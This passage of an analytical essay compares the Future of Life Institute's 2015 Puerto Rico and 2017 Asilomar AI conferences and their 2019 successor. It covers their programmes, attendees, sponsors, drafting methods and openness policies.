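| Small groups | 4.5 hours, loosely planned | 4 hours, for work on the draft principles |
| Release of talks | With the speaker's permission | With the speaker's permission |
| Main product | A research agenda | 23 principles |

### The same five subjects

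The sessions followed the same order at both meetings: an overview, economics, human-level AI, superintelligence, then law and ethics. Eight people gave a talk in the same session both times. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ryan Calo and Stuart Russell spoke in the overview, Andrew McAfee on economics, Demis Hassabis on human-level AI, Nick Bostrom and Tallinn on superintelligence, and Heather Roff on law and ethics.

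The 2015 overview had one review talk on each of the four subjects that followed. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, covered human-level AI, and Yoshua Bengio took over that topic in 2017. The only real addition was Viktoriya Krakovna's report on the workshop.

FLI had some reason to think this order worked. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Max Tegmark recalled that the AI developers, legal scholars and safety researchers in Puerto Rico were not usually in the same room, and that someone had advised him to put Valium in their drinks to prevent fistfights. But he said people were ready to listen to each other by the time Bostrom's session started. That session was the fourth of five and came after a day and a half of talks, meals and time on the beach, and the meals and beach time may have helped as much as the order did.

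The title of that session changed from "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" to "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is a process in which an AI improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and soon far surpasses people. The 2015 description also covered containing such a system and whether "friendly AI", a term associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, was possible. In 2017 FLI dropped this vocabulary and asked what would probably follow if somebody developed human-level AI. Sceptics can discuss that question more easily because they can answer it without assuming anything about how fast AI would then improve.

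Some of the people linked with the older vocabulary also had a smaller part in 2017. Yudkowsky was on the 2015 panel with Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who predicted in 1993 that superhuman AI would end "the human era". In 2017 Yudkowsky spoke only at the workshop, and Vinge is not on the guest list. But the 2017 panel was hardly cautious, since it included Musk and Ray Kurzweil.

The law session changed more than its place in the programme suggests. In 2015 its main concern was liability. In its description of the session, FLI imagined self-driving cars halving the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, and predicted that the makers would get "16000 lawsuits" instead of 16,000 thank-you notes. Nobody would know that the cars had saved them, but the families of those who still died could sue the makers. By 2017 the session also covered treaties and the fairness of algorithms,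 and included a panel with guests from the United Nations and human rights organisations.

### Who came back

Of the 79 people in the 2015 photograph, 46 are also named in Conn's caption to the 2017 photograph or in Conn's list of attendees missing from it. Hassabis, whom Conn named only in the programme, brings the total to 47. About three in five of the people photographed in Puerto Rico therefore came to Asilomar, where they made up about 30% of the guests.

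The lists are too incomplete for an exact count. The booklet of biographies for the first meeting, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), has 77 entries. Five are for people who are not in the photograph, and seven people in the photograph, including Sam Harris, have no entry. FLI may have compiled the booklet before the meeting, so an entry does not prove that someone attended. Nick Hay, a student of Russell's, has an entry for 2015 and is in the 2017 photograph, so he may be a 48th person who attended both.

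Peter Norvig and Eric Horvitz were on the committee but are missing from both 2015 lists. Horvitz is also missing from the 2017 lists, so he may have helped plan both meetings without attending either.

About 110 of the guests at Asilomar were new, and they changed the mix of companies considerably. At least 11 of the 77 biographies from 2015 belong to people who worked at Google or DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. None lists a current job at Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon or Baidu, all of which had someone at Asilomar. OpenAI was not founded until December 2015. Alphabet sent more people in 2017 than Google and DeepMind had in 2015, but they made up just under 10% of the guests, down from about 14%.

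This change probably did the most for the new purpose. A university can carry out a research agenda without Facebook's approval, but the principle against cutting corners on safety needed the support of competing companies. In 2015, most of the attendees from large AI laboratories worked for one company.

The newcomers also included prominent sceptics, such as Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who appear on neither 2015 list. Their presence made the support for the principles more informative and gave FLI a reason to choose wording that sceptics could accept.

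The meeting became somewhat less male. Eleven of the 77 biographies in the 2015 booklet, or 14%, refer to their subject as "she" or "her", compared with 22% of those sampled from the 2017 booklet. Nobody in the entries examined from either booklet had a current post in China or Russia.

FLI also lost some useful people, including David Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor who gave a talk in 2015 but is not on the 2017 list. He had spent nearly four years running the consumer protection bureau of the US Federal Trade Commission, where he supervised more than 430 lawyers, investigators and other staff. Before that, he had worked for over 25 years at Public Citizen Litigation Group, which handles public interest cases. Matt Scherer spoke at Asilomar about whether regulators and courts could manage the risks of AI, but nobody on the programme had experience comparable to Vladeck's in enforcing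 consumer law against companies.

The economists changed as well. Of the seven people FLI named for the 2015 economics session, only Brynjolfsson and McAfee came back. Those missing from the 2017 list include James Manyika of the consulting firm McKinsey, Michael Osborne of Oxford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto and Robin Hanson of George Mason University.

### Fewer planners and more sponsors

Four members of the 2015 scientific committee did not serve again: DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics at Imperial College London. FLI did not explain the change. The three founders might have been too busy, since DeepMind had become much more prominent after AlphaGo.

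The change made the committee less dependent on one company. Google and DeepMind held four of the eleven seats in 2015, counting Norvig's, while Google held one of seven in 2017. The proportion of members who worked for companies hardly changed, going from five of eleven to three of seven, because Francesca Rossi had joined IBM in the meantime. DeepMind stayed in touch with the organisers. All three of its founders spoke at Asilomar, and Krakovna, a local organiser of both meetings, had moved from Harvard to DeepMind.

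Nobody new joined the committee, although its task had changed. In 2015 it planned a meeting about research directions, so computer scientists were an obvious choice. The 2017 meeting was meant to produce norms on privacy, weapons and the sharing of wealth, but lawyers, philosophers and campaigners still took part only as guests and speakers.

Tallinn was the only outside funder named in both years. The four additional sponsors in 2017 were Musk, the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines, Open Philanthropy and Tamas, and all had links with the first meeting. Musk had spoken there. The Center's director, Tomaso Poggio, was in the photograph, as was Howie Lempel, who worked on Open Philanthropy's study of global catastrophic risks. Daniel Dewey held a research fellowship named after Tamas. FLI thus raised the money for a larger event from people it already knew, which is normal for a young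 charity, but the new sponsors did not bring in a new group of interests.

Of the 25 grant winners whom Conn listed as workshop speakers, 11 had been in Puerto Rico when Musk announced the gift. They included Bostrom and Owain Evans, who worked at Bostrom's institute. The New Yorker reported in 2015 that the institute was helping to evaluate the proposals, but this does not mean that it judged its own applications. People who had travelled to a conference on AI safety were also more likely than others to apply, which may explain some of the overlap. The other 14 speakers were new to FLI's conferences, so the grants did widen the pool of participants.

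The workshop continued the work of the Puerto Rico meeting and had little to do with the search for principles. Adding it let FLI pursue both purposes in one week without making the main conference longer, but as a result many guests learned about the research only from Krakovna's short summary.

### From an open discussion to a drafting task

In its 2015 programme, FLI called the early afternoons "Free play/breakout sessions on the beach". These sessions lasted two and a quarter hours on each of two days, and the programme listed no subject for the groups. After a coffee break, the groups had 15 minutes to report to everyone.

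Such loose planning suited a research agenda, because a list of promising topics can keep growing and ideas from different groups do not compete. Principles need agreed wording, which means choosing between rival versions. FLI therefore gave the Asilomar groups a text to work on and put their suggestions to all the participants in a final survey.

Much of the work came before the meeting. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), its staff read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of views on how people should manage the technology, and looked for overlaps. Patrick Lin told Conn that he supported the principles because they were something like a "meta-analysis" of earlier proposals, including those from Stanford, the White House and the engineers' association IEEE. Most of this material had appeared since the 2015 meeting, so FLI could hardly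 have used the same method then.

The new method gave participants more influence over the text. Guests could either sign the 2015 open letter as a whole or not sign it, whereas at Asilomar they could support one version of a principle and reject another. The organisers still wrote the initial draft, however, and subjects missing from it could be added only through the survey or a group's suggestion.

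FLI dropped the group reports from the 2017 programme, although knowing about disagreements mattered more at that meeting than in 2015. The groups' comments went to the organisers instead, which was efficient, but a guest who wanted to know why another table had objected to a principle had to ask someone who had sat there. In 2015, even 15 minutes of reports would have let everyone hear that a group had disagreed.

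The larger attendance also made long discussions harder. FLI described a typical Puerto Rico session as a few 20-minute talks followed by one panel. Three talks would have left up to two hours for the panel. On the last morning at Asilomar, two talks of that length would have left 140 minutes for three panels, or less than 50 minutes each. The main change was the increase from four panels to eight, as the individual panels were not clearly larger than before. FLI named only three or four panellists besides the speakers for each 2015 session, but its description implies that the speakers joined them, which would have made six to eight people.

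Having more panels allowed narrower subjects, which suited a meeting meant to produce separate principles on law, ethics and governance. The extra panels also kept a guest's chance of appearing on stage about the same. FLI named 29 speakers and panellists in 2015, just over a third of the people in the photograph, compared with 51 of 158 guests in 2017. Everyone else had less opportunity to ask questions, because nearly twice as many people shared the same 15 hours.

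### How much more open Asilomar was

The 2015 and 2017 meetings differed less in openness than they appear to. FLI kept the press out of Puerto Rico and promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. At Asilomar it again released talks only when the speakers agreed, this time calling the policy the FrieNDA.

Most speakers at both meetings agreed to have their talks posted. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) programme for 2015 links to slides for 13 of the 17 talks, all except those of Calo, Hassabis, Musk and Vladeck. *AI conference* (2015), FLI's short notice about the meeting, also mentions that most speakers had posted their talks. FLI published the programme, biographies and attendees' names too, so outsiders could learn who had come and roughly what the speakers had argued.

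The main improvement in 2017 was video. Slides leave out what a speaker adds aloud and do not record panel discussions. FLI's 2015 page has no recordings, so outsiders cannot watch the four Puerto Rico panels. All eight Asilomar panels are available to watch.

The public had more reason to want access to the meeting in 2017 than in 2015. Anyone can judge a research agenda by reading it and asking whether the problems are real, but norms presented as having a whole field's support need evidence of that support. The drafting at Asilomar was still as private as the conversations in Puerto Rico had been.

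### The return to Puerto Rico in 2019

In January 2019, FLI held a third conference, in Puerto Rico. *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) gives the programme, which shows which parts of the Asilomar format the organisers wanted to keep. They again held a two-day workshop before a two-and-a-half-day conference, divided the conference into five sessions and left time for small groups after lunch. FLI again used the FrieNDA and released talks only with the speakers' approval.

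The subjects changed far more than they had between 2015 and 2017. The five sessions were an overview, the "destination" people should aim for, technical safety, strategy and governance, and action items. Economics, which had filled a whole session at both earlier meetings, was reduced to one 40-minute panel on how people could find income and purpose if AGI made everyone unemployable. Gronlund said that many new groups were now working on present and near-future AI, so FLI wanted to look further ahead.

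Bostrom had raised a related problem in 2015, when he told The New Yorker he feared that researchers' growing interest in privacy, unemployment and driverless cars would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term". He allowed that building bridges to other communities might be useful. The first two conferences did this by giving each community its own session. In 2019 FLI devoted nearly the whole programme to longer-term concerns, which left less for people who came mainly for present problems.

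FLI also used its survey differently. In Puerto Rico in 2015, a survey had asked how long it would take for an AI to reason indistinguishably from a human. At Asilomar, the final survey identified the statements that at least 90% supported. In 2019 FLI looked for the questions on which a survey of participants showed the greatest disagreement and gave each one a panel:

- Should we build superintelligence?
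- What should happen to humans?
- Who or what should be in control?
- Would we prefer AGI to be conscious?
- What goal should civilisation strive for?

Some of these touch on matters that the Asilomar principles seemed to have settled. One principle holds that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. Another allows superintelligence only if it serves widely shared ethical ideals and benefits everyone, not just one state or organisation. A person can accept the second and still think that nobody should build superintelligence, because it sets a condition for building it but doesn't recommend doing so. The survey suggests that 90% support for a broadly worded principle had left a lot of disagreement about what to do, though it does not prove that anyone had changed their mind, because the 2019 guests were not the same group as in 2017.

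FLI also addressed other complaints about Asilomar. Scott Alexander had noted the lack of contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers, and the 2019 programme included people from Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tencent and Russia's Higher School of Economics. Brian Tse of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave an overview talk on a "global community of shared future in AGI". Hassabis, Musk, LeCun and Sam Altman, who were all on stage in 2017, are not on the 2019 programme. If they did not come, the meeting gained contact with China but had less access to the people who ran the leading Western laboratories.

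The small groups at the main conference became optional again, as they had more or less been in 2015. FLI moved the assigned tasks to the workshop, where groups discussed goals and possible scenarios and reported back. On the last morning, everyone voted electronically to rank the action items. Dan Weld had complained that the Asilomar principles didn't indicate which ones mattered most, which a ranking can at least do.
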